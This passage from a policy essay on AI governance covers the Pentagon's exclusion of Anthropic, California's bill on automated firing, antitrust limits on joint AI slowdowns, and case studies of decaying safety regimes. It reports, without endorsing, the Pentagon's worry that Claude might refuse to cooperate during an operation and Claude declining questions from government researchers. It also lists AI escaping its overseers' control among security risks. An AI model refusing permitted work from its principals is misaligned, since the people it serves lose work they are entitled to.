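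The Pentagon also made a safety argument. It feared that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports two pieces of evidence for this concern. Claude had turned down questions from researchers at a government agency, and Anthropic had objected that a possible Pentagon operation would violate the company's terms of use. The majority found the concern reasonable and held that the law did not require malicious intent, but the dissenting judge thought it did.

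Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court will probably agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. In late November the dispute was unresolved and the appeals court's ruling still stood.

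Anthropic kept its limits despite the pressure. It says the exclusion lost it billions of dollars in business, but it still listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A company with many other customers can apparently survive losing a very powerful one. But the limits protect fewer people if the Pentagon uses other companies' models for the same work, just as an unchanged law protects less when production moves abroad.

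Competition gave the Pentagon an alternative supplier, but the heaviest penalty, the designation, came from legal powers that ordinary customers do not have. In a court filing, 17 former national-security officials argued that no company could keep its safety commitments if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could lead to such a designation (MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). Their argument is a prediction, but other developers can see how Anthropic was penalized for refusing.

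### Firing by software in California

California's legislature has tried twice to stop employers from leaving dismissals to software. The first bill, in 2025, would have required human input before an employer disciplined or fired someone and banned uses such as inferring a worker's religion. Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it as overly broad. According to HR Dive, he also objected that it would impose notification requirements on businesses that used "even the most innocuous tools".

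On 31 August 2026 the legislature approved a new version, SB 947, which would bar employers from relying solely on an automated system to fire or discipline workers (Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight*). If an employer relied mainly on such a system, a person would have to review and corroborate the system's conclusion. Workers could find out whether an employer had used AI against them and ask for the data behind the decision (Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours*).

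A manager would find it harder to meet a duty to corroborate the software's score just by signing off than to meet a duty to have a person involved, because corroboration requires some reason besides the score. If software flags 40 warehouse workers for slow work, the manager might have to find out whether a conveyor belt had broken down. Access to the data gives workers a way to challenge a manager who didn't check. Colorado's new law similarly lets people correct false data and ask for human review. Newsom's published objections concerned the first bill's breadth and its burden on business rather than competition from other states. Because that bill never became law, replacing it with a narrower one does not weaken any existing safeguard.

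### When the machine is more accurate

A person who checks a very accurate machine may add more errors than they remove. Suppose software makes 1,000 decisions and gets 20 wrong. A reviewer catches half of the errors but also overturns 3% of the 980 correct decisions, or about 29. That leaves 39 errors instead of 20. In this example, the check improves accuracy only if the reviewer overturns less than about 1% of correct decisions.

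*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found a similar pattern. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to improve results when people were better at the task and worsen them when the AI was better. Green also cites evidence that algorithms can make some predictions more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants, but adds that many algorithms in use have high error rates.

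A Swedish trial of breast screening shows how a limit can be relaxed on the basis of good evidence. Normally two radiologists read each scan. Lång and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 80,033 women either to this procedure or to one in which AI rated each scan's risk and usually only one radiologist read it. Screening detected 244 cancers in the AI group and 203 in the other group. The AI group required 44% fewer readings and had no increase in false alarms. The trial provided this evidence before any wider change, and a radiologist still looked at every scan.

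The case for relaxing a limit is weaker when some errors do far more harm than others. One mistaken missile strike can do more harm than a thousand slightly slower decisions, so average accuracy is a poor guide to whether a person should approve each attack. A trial on ordinary cases also cannot show how a machine will behave in a war unlike anything in its training. People may also prefer a human decision, even if it is slightly more likely to be wrong, because they can question the person who made it.

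Green proposes instead moving the main check from each decision to the choice of system. Before adopting an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to justify its use in writing and provide evidence that any human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan. This review takes no more work when the system makes more decisions, so a faster machine gives the agency less reason to skip it than to skip checks on each decision. But the agency would need to repeat the review whenever the vendor substantially changed the model, and AI developers now release new models every few months.

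## Do competition rules reduce the pressure or add to it?

Critch cites antitrust law as one reason the boards in his example don't agree to keep checking their automated chief executives. Rivals that agree to work more slowly look like a cartel, a group of firms that jointly limit what they sell. Competition rules may therefore forbid the agreement that would relieve the pressure.

The same rules also limit the power of the firms that safeguards are meant to bind. Suppose one company supplies all the AI that a country's hospitals use. If it threatens to leave over a safety law, the health minister may have to back down. With four suppliers, the minister can enforce the law even if one leaves. Merger law helps stop four suppliers from becoming one, but it also keeps four competitors in the race. Armstrong and colleagues suggested merging teams to make a race less dangerous, and merger law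 could block such mergers.

### Do firms under pressure take more risks?

In *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), the economist Nancy Rose compared the finances and accident records of 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. Less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents and incidents, and the pattern was clearest among the smaller ones. But recessions and bad management can reduce profits as well as competition can. American airline accident rates also kept falling after Congress opened fares and routes to competition in 1978. Airlines competing on price still had to meet federal safety standards.

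Michael Keeley's *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990) explains why a profitable firm might be more careful. Suppose a risky lending strategy would raise a bank's expected profit this year by $10 million but add a 5% chance of failure. If the bank's future profits are worth $300 million to its owners, the gamble costs them $15 million on average, so they refuse it. If competition reduces those future profits to $100 million, the gamble costs only $5 million and they accept. Deposit insurance makes such gambles more attractive, because insured depositors have no reason to demand higher interest from a reckless bank. Keeley found that American banks with more market power held more capital and paid less to borrow from large uninsured depositors, who evidently thought them safer. He inferred market power from banks' market values, which may also reflect good management.

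Boyd and De Nicoló (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, showed that competition can also make banks safer, because it can lead their borrowers to take less risk. A business that borrows $1 million and can safely earn $100,000 a year keeps $40,000 if it pays 6% interest. If a bank with little competition charges 12%, the safe plan no longer covers the interest, and the owner has a reason to try something riskier. Competition lowers the interest rate, so borrowers take fewer risks and fewer of them default. This result is theoretical, and Martinez-Miera and Repullo (2010) later pointed out that lower rates also reduce the income banks use to absorb losses. In their model, adding banks generally makes failure less likely at first and then more likely.

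The two mechanisms differ in who takes the risk, but both depend on somebody else paying for failure. In Keeley's account, owners can lose only the value of their bank, and the deposit insurer pays the rest. In the other, a borrower who goes bankrupt leaves the bank with the loss. If owners had to pay the full loss, thinner profits would give them much less reason to gamble.

The public would suffer most of the harm from an AI catastrophe, so Keeley's account suggests that a developer with large, secure future profits would be more careful than one struggling to survive. But if the winner will take almost everything, even the leader's profits aren't secure, because it can lose them by falling behind as well as by causing a disaster. High profits also don't help when a company fails to notice a danger. Reducing the number of competitors is therefore an unreliable way to improve safety, and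 it leaves regulators facing stronger firms. A minimum standard that binds every firm, like the one for airlines, doesn't have this drawback.

### Are competition rules eroding too?

In January 2025 the British government replaced Marcus Bokkerink, the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business. Ministers wanted regulators to do more for economic growth. In May they published a "strategic steer" that told the CMA to support growth and investment and to avoid duplicating the work of foreign agencies. The CMA also said it would be more willing to wait and see how other agencies dealt with global mergers.

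The government could reasonably defend the steer on the grounds that elected ministers may set a regulator's priorities and that slow merger reviews can discourage useful investment. The steer does not bind the CMA, which still decides individual cases. In October 2025 the CMA designated Google and Apple as having "strategic market status", which lets it impose special rules on them. According to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026), it also opened an investigation in February 2026 into suspected information-sharing between hotel chains.

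This defence offers no evidence that market power has become less harmful. If the CMA leaves a merger to foreign agencies that would not have protected British customers, its merger control has weakened. But the designations show that the CMA's work has not weakened in every area.

The European Union's Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest online platforms treat customers and rivals, came under pressure from the United States. In February 2025 the White House threatened tariffs in response to foreign rules and fines for American technology companies. Two months later the European Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the Act, far below the maximum of 10% of worldwide revenue. Some critics suspected that the Commission was avoiding a trade war. But moderate penalties are defensible for the first fines under a new law, and in November 2025 the Commission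 began investigating whether the Act should cover Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. There is stronger evidence that the United States tried to weaken enforcement than that it succeeded.

American enforcement is also hard to interpret. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a shift from breaking companies up towards settlements and rules of conduct. In September 2026, for example, a judge rejected the Justice Department's request to make Google sell its advertising exchange, so that outcome doesn't show that the department was reluctant to act. The department did decline to challenge Paramount's purchase of Warner Bros., but 12 states sued instead and won conditions. California has also passed its own law against unlawful monopolies.

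Competition law could lose its effect even if enforcers remain determined. In *Antitrust After the Coming Wave*, Crane (2024) argues that AI will favour a few enormous firms and help them collude or exclude rivals without breaking existing prohibitions. He expects governments eventually to regulate the goals companies program into their AI instead, though he calls such forecasts inherently speculative. Courts have so far found ways to apply old law to new software. Two American appeals courts have asked whether a pricing algorithm pools competitors' private data, and the law firm Mayer Brown notes that European enforcers can act against such pooling without proving a formal agreement.

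### What may rival AI developers agree on?

American law condemns some agreements, such as price-fixing, almost automatically. It weighs others by their effects on competition, under the "rule of reason". In 1978 the Supreme Court considered the National Society of Professional Engineers' ban on competitive bidding. The society argued that engineers who competed on price would do cheap, dangerous work. The Court rejected this defence because the law does not let competitors argue that competition itself is harmful.

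A shared safety test fits more easily within the law because it can give customers a better product. An agreement to slow down because competition makes AI dangerous is much more like the engineers' argument. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* makes a similar distinction. It treats joint testing and sharing information about technical threats as probably acceptable, partly because American agencies said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. It treats coordinating release dates or the pace of development as much riskier.

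European law prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and the treaty specifically mentions limits on technical development. An agreement is exempt if it brings progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, imposes only necessary restrictions and leaves real competition. Guidelines from 2023 treat technical standards favourably when anyone can take part, the process is transparent, access is on fair terms and compliance is voluntary. A voluntary safety standard is easy to defend in law, but it offers weak protection against competitive pressure because firms can ignore it.

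| What developers agree | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| To share attacks, faults and defences | Plausibly lawful if they leave out prices, costs and business plans | Plausibly lawful on similar terms |
| To design common tests | Plausibly lawful if each decides alone what to release | Plausibly lawful if the process is open and use is voluntary |
| To withhold any model that fails a common test | Uncertain | Uncertain; they must justify the restriction |
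| To pause training together | Doubtful | Doubtful, because it limits technical development |

Rivals who discuss safety can also agree to provide less of it. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum, although they had the technology to do so. Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the agreement.

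### The 2026 proposals

Senior staff at several leading AI developers raised the subject first, in the "Pacing the Frontier" letter they signed in July 2026. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the letter acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

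On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. He asked the government to mediate the companies' discussions or at least permit them through a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI publicly agreed with the call to slow down. But according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), Sam Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption to begin. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reported that President Trump dismissed the calls two days later.

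Six days after the essay appeared, four subscribers to AI services sued the four companies on behalf of paying customers across the country. They alleged that the companies had illegally agreed to slow development, which would make the subscriptions less valuable. Huamani reports that the subscribers do not object to a company slowing down by itself. They may find it hard to prove that public statements of support amounted to an agreement. They would also have to show harm. Legal 500 describes a judge dismissing consumers' claims against Google because they lacked evidence that they would otherwise have had better search engines.

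The suit could still make companies more cautious. American plaintiffs who win antitrust damages receive three times their losses, so a loss of $20 each for 20 million subscribers would cost the companies $1.2 billion. When courts decide whether rivals have colluded, they also look for behaviour that would make no sense for a firm acting alone. A company that paused at great cost might therefore seem to be following an agreement, even if it had decided independently.

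The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill that U.S. Senators Adam Schiff (Democrat) and Jim Banks (Republican) introduced on 23 July, would exempt two kinds of cooperation from antitrust law. Companies could exchange information or assistance about serious AI security risks, and they could agree to delay or limit the training, testing, release or use of AI to reduce those risks. The risks include theft by foreign adversaries, help with weapons of mass destruction, damage to critical infrastructure, and AI that escapes its overseers' control.

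*Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026) presents the bill mainly as a defence against foreign laboratories that train their models on American models' answers. The bill's provision on joint delays goes much further. Google and several AI safety groups endorsed the bill.

Companies planning a joint delay would first have to tell the Justice Department in writing what the risk was and what they intended to restrict, but they would not need its approval. If sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that only an insubstantial part of what they did, if any, served another purpose. The Attorney General could seek an injunction if they failed to prove this, or if their agreement was likely to increase AI security risks overall.

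Congress had not passed the exemption by the start of December. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had earlier secured a narrow version in the annual defence bill. Lau and colleagues describe negotiations over the defence bill that centred on chip exports by 1 December. The separate bill will lapse when a new Congress begins in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

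### Safety agreement or cartel?

Just Security argues for legal protection on the grounds that antitrust law is a central reason AI developers don't agree to take more time before releases. Altman's reply to Amodei suggests that the law deters some useful work less than this argument implies. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, also said that legitimate safety cooperation needs no exemption, but his argument applies much better to sharing threat reports than to a joint pause.

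Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, and many preferred guidance from the agencies. For example, the Justice Department can tell companies in a "business review letter" whether it would challenge a planned agreement. Agencies can revise guidance more easily than Congress can amend a law. But guidance doesn't bind private plaintiffs, so it would not have stopped the subscribers' lawsuit. Only a statute could give companies firm protection against such suits.

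Opponents of an exemption fear that the companies want protection from competition. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that companies have sought a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown, which goes beyond the "narrow waiver" in Amodei's essay.

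An enforcer could struggle to tell whether companies agreed to delay their models to fix a dangerous fault or to avoid spending money. Suppose four companies agree to postpone their next models by six months, and each saves $1 billion on computing while customers keep paying for the old ones. Their profits would rise whatever their reason for the delay.

Tighter conditions would make abuse harder:

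- **Approval.** The government could have to approve a joint delay before it begins, except in an emergency, when companies could act first and seek approval within days.
- **A reason to end.** The agreement could name the fault and the test that would show it was fixed, and expire after a few months unless officials renewed it. The Schiff–Banks bill has no expiry date for the exemption or for agreements made under it.
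- **Publicity.** The bill keeps companies' notices secret. Publishing them without dangerous technical details would let customers and smaller developers object.
- **Explicit prohibitions.** The bill's list of forbidden conduct, such as fixing prices or dividing up markets, refers only to its information-sharing provision. Congress could apply the list to joint delays too.
- **Freedom to do more.** Each company could remain free to take extra precautions, so that an agreement could not set a ceiling on safety as the German carmakers' did.

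Government approval would depend on an Antitrust Division whose leadership is in doubt. Its head stepped down in February 2026, and Law360's *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers* reports that Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward took direct control in June without a formal announcement. A company with influence over the division might win approval for a harmful agreement, just as clients can influence the auditors and raters they choose.

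Congress could make an exemption unnecessary by letting a regulator order a delay. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk". Companies that obeyed would be following the law rather than an agreement with their rivals. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the subscribers who sued accept that companies may ask Congress or the White House for regulation. An order would also bind a company that refused to join a voluntary pause, but not a developer outside American jurisdiction. An American exemption is also limited geographically, because European law can still apply to an agreement that restricts competition in Europe, wherever the companies made it.

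## How did earlier safety regimes decay?

Regulatory capture, jurisdictional arbitrage, metric gaming and competitive disadvantage can weaken the same safeguard for decades. Official inquiries after disasters have traced several of these declines, most of which consisted of decisions that seemed reasonable to the people who made them. Two theories explain how safeguards can decay without anyone deciding to be reckless.

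### Drift towards an unseen limit

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, pictured work as movement within three limits. Beyond one the firm goes bankrupt, beyond another staff have too much work, and beyond the third an accident happens. He argued that managers push work away from bankruptcy by demanding efficiency, while staff push it away from overload by looking for easier ways to do the job. Together, these pressures tend to move work towards the accident limit. People constantly try small variations and keep the ones that save time and do no visible harm.

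A firm can see in its accounts that bankruptcy is near, but it is harder to see how close it is to the limit of safe operation, especially where several protections back one another up. Suppose a plant runs a dangerous operation 100 times a year and has four independent protections, each of which fails one time in ten. An accident happens only if all four fail at once, so the chance of an accident in any year is about 1%. If the plant stops maintaining one protection, the chance rises to about 10%, but the plant saves money and still has no accident in nine years out of ten. Another department may then neglect a second protection, without either department knowing what the other has done, and the chance rises to about 63%.

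Rasmussen applied this account to the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 after leaving port with its bow doors open. People responsible for the ship's design, cargo, passenger numbers and timetable had each tried to save money or time, and none of them could see how their choices combined. He also described how competition weakened the outside checks on shipping in the depressed market of the 1980s. Competition neutralised insurers and national authorities, and shipowners influenced the societies that certified their ships.

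Rasmussen's theory also casts doubt on some common remedies, because workers tend to use up a wider safety margin and a safety campaign works only while it continues. He preferred to make the limit of safe operation visible and let people practise working near it. A later simulation, *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, reproduced the drift he described. This supports the logic of his account but doesn't establish how often real organisations drift this way.

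The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied NASA, which had seen signs of danger before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in one of its booster rockets. Engineers had found damaged seals after earlier flights. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes how they investigated the damage and tried to fix it, and how NASA came to accept the risk because the shuttle kept returning. The engineers compared new damage with damage they had already accepted, so the standard loosened a little each time. The night before the launch, engineers warned about the cold but did not have enough data to persuade the managers.

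In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan attributes the disaster to a mistake rather than misconduct, and calls the process by which safety standards slipped the "normalization of deviance". NASA was under pressure to keep to a launch schedule, but no competitor was about to launch a cheaper shuttle, so safety standards can slip even without rivalry.

### American offshore drilling

From 1982, the Minerals Management Service (MMS) regulated oil drilling in American federal waters. Companies needed its approval to drill and had to test their blowout preventers, the stacks of valves meant to seal a well in an emergency. The agency also leased the seabed to the companies and collected the government's royalties.

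Politicians and voters wanted more oil. In 1995 Congress waived royalties on many new deepwater leases. According to Carrigan's *Reform in Real Time*, every offshore law Congress passed from then until 2009 mainly encouraged drilling or raised revenue. In 1990 Americans told Gallup by almost four to one that protecting the environment mattered more than economic growth, but by early 2010 those who put growth first led by 15 percentage points.

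Oversight weakened mainly because it failed to grow with the industry. The number of producing deepwater wells rose from 65 in 1985 to more than 600 in 2009, while inspectors increased only from 55 to 58 over about 20 years. In 1991 the MMS proposed that companies run a formal programme for finding and controlling hazards. Union of Concerned Scientists' *BP and Other Companies Exploited a Regulatory Agency* quotes the official inquiry's finding that industry and sceptical political appointees repeatedly delayed or blocked this effort. The programme was still voluntary in 2010.

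From 2004 to 2009, the legal scholar Weaver notes, offshore workers died in American waters at more than four times the rate per hour worked in European waters. Reports prepared for the MMS repeatedly warned about blowout preventers. But between 1996 and 2009, Congress held only one hearing with MMS witnesses that gave regulation much attention, compared with 22 in the previous 14 years, and that one was mostly about drilling on land. The industry's record was reassuring, since offshore operations had spilled only about 121,000 barrels in 35 years. Less than three weeks before the disaster, President Obama said that oil rigs generally didn't cause spills.

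On 20 April 2010, BP's Macondo well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon rig. Eleven workers died, and an estimated 4.9 million barrels of oil entered the Gulf of Mexico. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling concluded that BP and its contractors Halliburton and Transocean could have prevented the blowout. It blamed their mistakes and described complacency in both industry and government.

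MMS employees had also accepted gifts from oil companies, and two had sexual relationships with industry contacts. But they worked in the part of the agency that collected royalties, so their conduct is poor evidence that the safety inspectors were captured. The blocked hazard programme is better evidence, because it links industry resistance to a particular protection.

The government quickly suspended deepwater drilling for several months, tightened the tests on blowout preventers, required outside experts to check well designs and made the hazard programme compulsory. It also split the MMS so that one agency leased the seabed and another enforced safety rules. Public concern faded within months. In March 2011 Gallup found that Americans who put economic growth ahead of the environment outnumbered those who put the environment first by 18 percentage points, a wider gap than before the spill.

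Some of the repairs then weakened. In 2019 the Interior Department revised a post-spill rule. Project On Government Oversight's *Trump Administration Pulls Punches in Drilling Safety Rollback* reports that $919 million of the expected savings came from testing blowout preventers less often. BP put its losses from the spill at $67 billion. If another spill cost the same, the savings would exceed the expected added losses only if less frequent testing raised the chance of a spill by less than about 1.4 percentage points over the same period. Staff had wanted to keep the test frequency unchanged, but someone removed this from internal memos, according to a Wall Street Journal report that the Society of Environmental Journalists (2020) excerpted.

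In July 2026 the department merged the leasing and safety agencies again, promising to keep all existing protections (Department of the Interior, 2026). In Holland & Knight's *Shrunken Offshore Energy Regulator Faces an Outsize Challenge* (2026), the energy lawyer Jim Noe attributes the merger to a long-standing wish for efficiency rather than to industry pressure. *‘Exceedingly reckless’* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that officials who examined the agency's oversight after the spill oppose the merger. It may matter less than either side suggests, because Carrigan found that the original split had barely changed how the staff worked together. The reduced testing is clearer evidence that safeguards have eroded.

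Carrigan also defends symbolic reforms when public alarm is brief, because a reform with little practical effect avoids locking in rules that voters will soon stop wanting. That makes sense if voters have weighed the danger and accepted it, but it is less convincing if they have merely stopped thinking about it. The drop in newspaper coverage between May 2010 and March 2011 did not make deepwater drilling safer.

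### Japan's nuclear regulator

Before 2011, Japan's reactors were licensed and inspected by the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, which belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Operators had to show that their plants could withstand expected earthquakes and tsunamis. New guidelines in 2006 required the agency to have operators recheck older plants.

The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had little reason to fear losing customers to a rival, because Japanese utilities were mostly regional monopolies. An inquiry set up by Japan's parliament described other pressures in its 2012 report. Nuclear power had become less profitable, and TEPCO wanted to cut costs. The utilities also feared that stricter rules would help people who were suing them and force them to shut reactors for long periods.

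After the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, Japanese regulators decided in 1992 to leave precautions against severe accidents to the operators. The following year they concluded that plants did not have to prepare for a long loss of all electrical power, and had the companies help write the justification. TEPCO was due to finish its checks under the 2006 guidelines in 2009 but postponed them to 2016. The Fukushima inquiry found that the utilities' trade federation had lobbied against new requirements and that the regulators had in effect become captives of the industry they supervised.

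TEPCO's engineers estimated in 2008 that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. The company's official estimate was about 6 metres, and the older reactors stood on ground 10 metres above the sea. Managers asked for more research instead of building defences. TEPCO gave the regulator the higher figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami struck.

Four days later, a tsunami of roughly that height flooded the plant and cut off almost all its power. Three reactors melted down, and more than 150,000 people left their homes. The inquiry called the accident "man-made".

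Japan's reforms went much further than those in the Gulf. Japan shut all its reactors, and a new Nuclear Regulation Authority, separate from the ministry, took over in September 2012. Its standards apply to old plants as well as new ones, and in 2024 it refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because it couldn't rule out an active fault underneath. After the disaster Japan also limited reactors to 40 years of operation, with a possible extension to 60, but it has since loosened this limit. A law passed in 2023 lets operators exclude years when a reactor was shut down for regulatory reasons, so some plants can be older than 60 when they close. The law also requires safety reviews at least every ten years for plants over 30 years old, which may partly make up for the change. One of the authority's five commissioners voted against the proposal.

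### Boeing certifies its own aircraft

An aircraft maker needs the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to certify that a new design meets American safety standards. The FAA has long let some of the maker's employees do part of this work on its behalf, because it could not hire enough specialists to check every component itself. Under a system that Boeing joined in 2009, the company selected these employees and they reported to its managers.

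Competition put direct pressure on Boeing. In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of its best-selling plane. American Airlines, which had long bought mainly from Boeing, ordered it in July 2011, and within weeks Boeing launched the 737 MAX instead of designing a new aircraft. Airlines wanted their pilots to be able to switch from the older 737 to the MAX without expensive simulator training, and Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if regulators required it.

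The MAX's larger engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. Boeing employees agreed in 2013 to describe MCAS as part of an existing system, partly because calling it new might lead to more certification work and training. Boeing later made the software much more powerful and let a single sensor activate it. The FAA staff who decided on pilot training didn't know about this change, and they allowed Boeing to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

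Meanwhile, the FAA delegated more of the work to Boeing. Boeing managed 28 of 87 certification plans (32%) near the start and 79 of 91 (87%) by November 2016, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. Delegation on that scale depended on employees being free to object, but in a 2016 survey by Boeing, 39% of respondents perceived possible undue pressure in their work for the FAA.

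A House of Representatives committee described other warnings in its 2020 report. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when the MCAS software activated wrongly, and considered the result catastrophic. On 29 October 2018, a 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia after a faulty sensor triggered MCAS. The FAA then estimated that, without a correction, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It warned pilots but let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019, a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia. The two crashes killed 346 people.

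Three weeks before the first MAX crash, Congress passed a law that encouraged the FAA to delegate even more. Authorities grounded the plane after the second crash, and the US grounding lasted 20 months. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 gave the FAA the power to approve the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, and penalised managers who interfered with them. It also required manufacturers to disclose systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command, and restricted delegation of novel safety-critical features.

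The new law required any plane certified after December 2022 to have a modern system for alerting crews to faults, but Boeing had not finished certifying two versions of the MAX that lacked one. Congress exempted them and required other safety improvements to MAX aircraft in return. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a MAX in flight because workers had left off its bolts. This manufacturing failure does not mean the certification reforms failed, but the FAA had also been overseeing Boeing's factories. The agency then limited Boeing's production, so poor quality directly cost the company money.

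### Drug review under a deadline

American law requires companies to prove that a new medicine is safe and effective before they sell it. In the 1980s the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often took more than two years to decide. Companies were losing sales, and many of the people the rule protected, including patients with AIDS and other serious illnesses, demanded faster access to treatments that might save them.

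Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and the agency has to meet review-time targets. It agreed to decide on 90% of standard applications within 12 months, later shortened to 10, and 90% of the most urgent within six. A company pays even if the FDA rejects its drug, and it cannot go to another American regulator, so the fees do not create the same incentive as those in Gujarat or at New York's garages. But the law must be renewed every five years, and the FDA negotiates the targets with the industry before each renewal.

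A deadline measures how fast a reviewer works, not how thoroughly. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that the FDA approved an unusually large number of drugs in the two months before a deadline. These drugs had 5.5 times the odds of later withdrawal for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of receiving the FDA's strongest warning, compared with drugs approved at other times.

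Withdrawals were rare, so the first figure is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 27.8. If 1% of other drugs were withdrawn, that interval would mean a withdrawal rate of about 1.3% to 22% for drugs approved just before a deadline. FDA staff disputed the result, saying the study had misclassified some drugs, and found no reliable difference in their own analysis. Carpenter and his colleagues corrected their data and defended the main conclusion. A 2012 study by Carpenter and others again linked approvals just before deadlines to more safety problems. Both studies were observational, so drugs that took reviewers almost until the deadline may have been more troublesome to begin with, although the researchers tried to allow for this.

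The overall effect of the 1992 law looks better. In 2002 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 3.10% of new drugs approved in the eight years before the fees began were later withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with 3.47% of those approved in the eight years after. With so few withdrawals, the difference could easily be chance. Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster access saved at least 140,000 years of life and that unsafe drugs caused the loss of at most about 56,000.

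The fees paid for more reviewers, so the FDA could decide faster without doing less work on each drug. The deadline may have weakened some reviews even though the law as a whole benefited patients. In 2007, three years after Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx, Congress also strengthened the safeguard by letting the FDA require new safety studies and label changes after a drug goes on sale.

### How much did competition contribute?

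| | Capture | Arbitrage | Metric gaming | Competitive disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offshore drilling | Industry and political appointees delayed the hazard programme | Slight: the rig flew the Marshall Islands' flag, but American rules covered the well | Little evidence | Weaker than the political demand for oil |
| Nuclear power in Japan | Strong evidence of industry influence | None: a reactor cannot move | TEPCO admitted in 2002 that it had falsified inspection records | Weak: TEPCO was a regional monopoly |
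| Boeing 737 MAX | Boeing selected and managed the FAA's representatives | Little evidence | Boeing described new software as part of an old system | Strong: Airbus had a more efficient plane |
| Drug review | Possible: industry helps to negotiate the targets | Slight: companies could launch first abroad | Approvals cluster before deadlines | Companies gained from speed, but so did patients |

Of the four cases, only Boeing clearly shows competition between firms weakening a safeguard. Japan's safeguard decayed under a regional monopoly, and the American government encouraged offshore drilling for its own reasons. Regulatory arbitrage contributed little to any of the four, so they are weaker evidence about AI developers that can move than the Office of Thrift Supervision case is.

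Regulatory capture features in all three disasters. The Japanese inquiry comes closest to the proof Carpenter and Moss ask for, because it identified what the industry lobbied against, which protections the regulators then failed to require, and what harm followed. A monopoly can also capture its regulator, perhaps more easily than several rivals could.

### What the safe regimes would add

Inquiries start from a disaster, so they rarely examine organisations that took the same shortcuts without one. Suppose 200 companies work under heavy cost pressure and 10 of them have a disaster. Investigators would find cost pressure in all ten cases, even though 95% of the companies under that pressure had no disaster. Rasmussen also drew much of his evidence from accident reports, so his theory may describe how disasters develop but not predict which organisations will have one.

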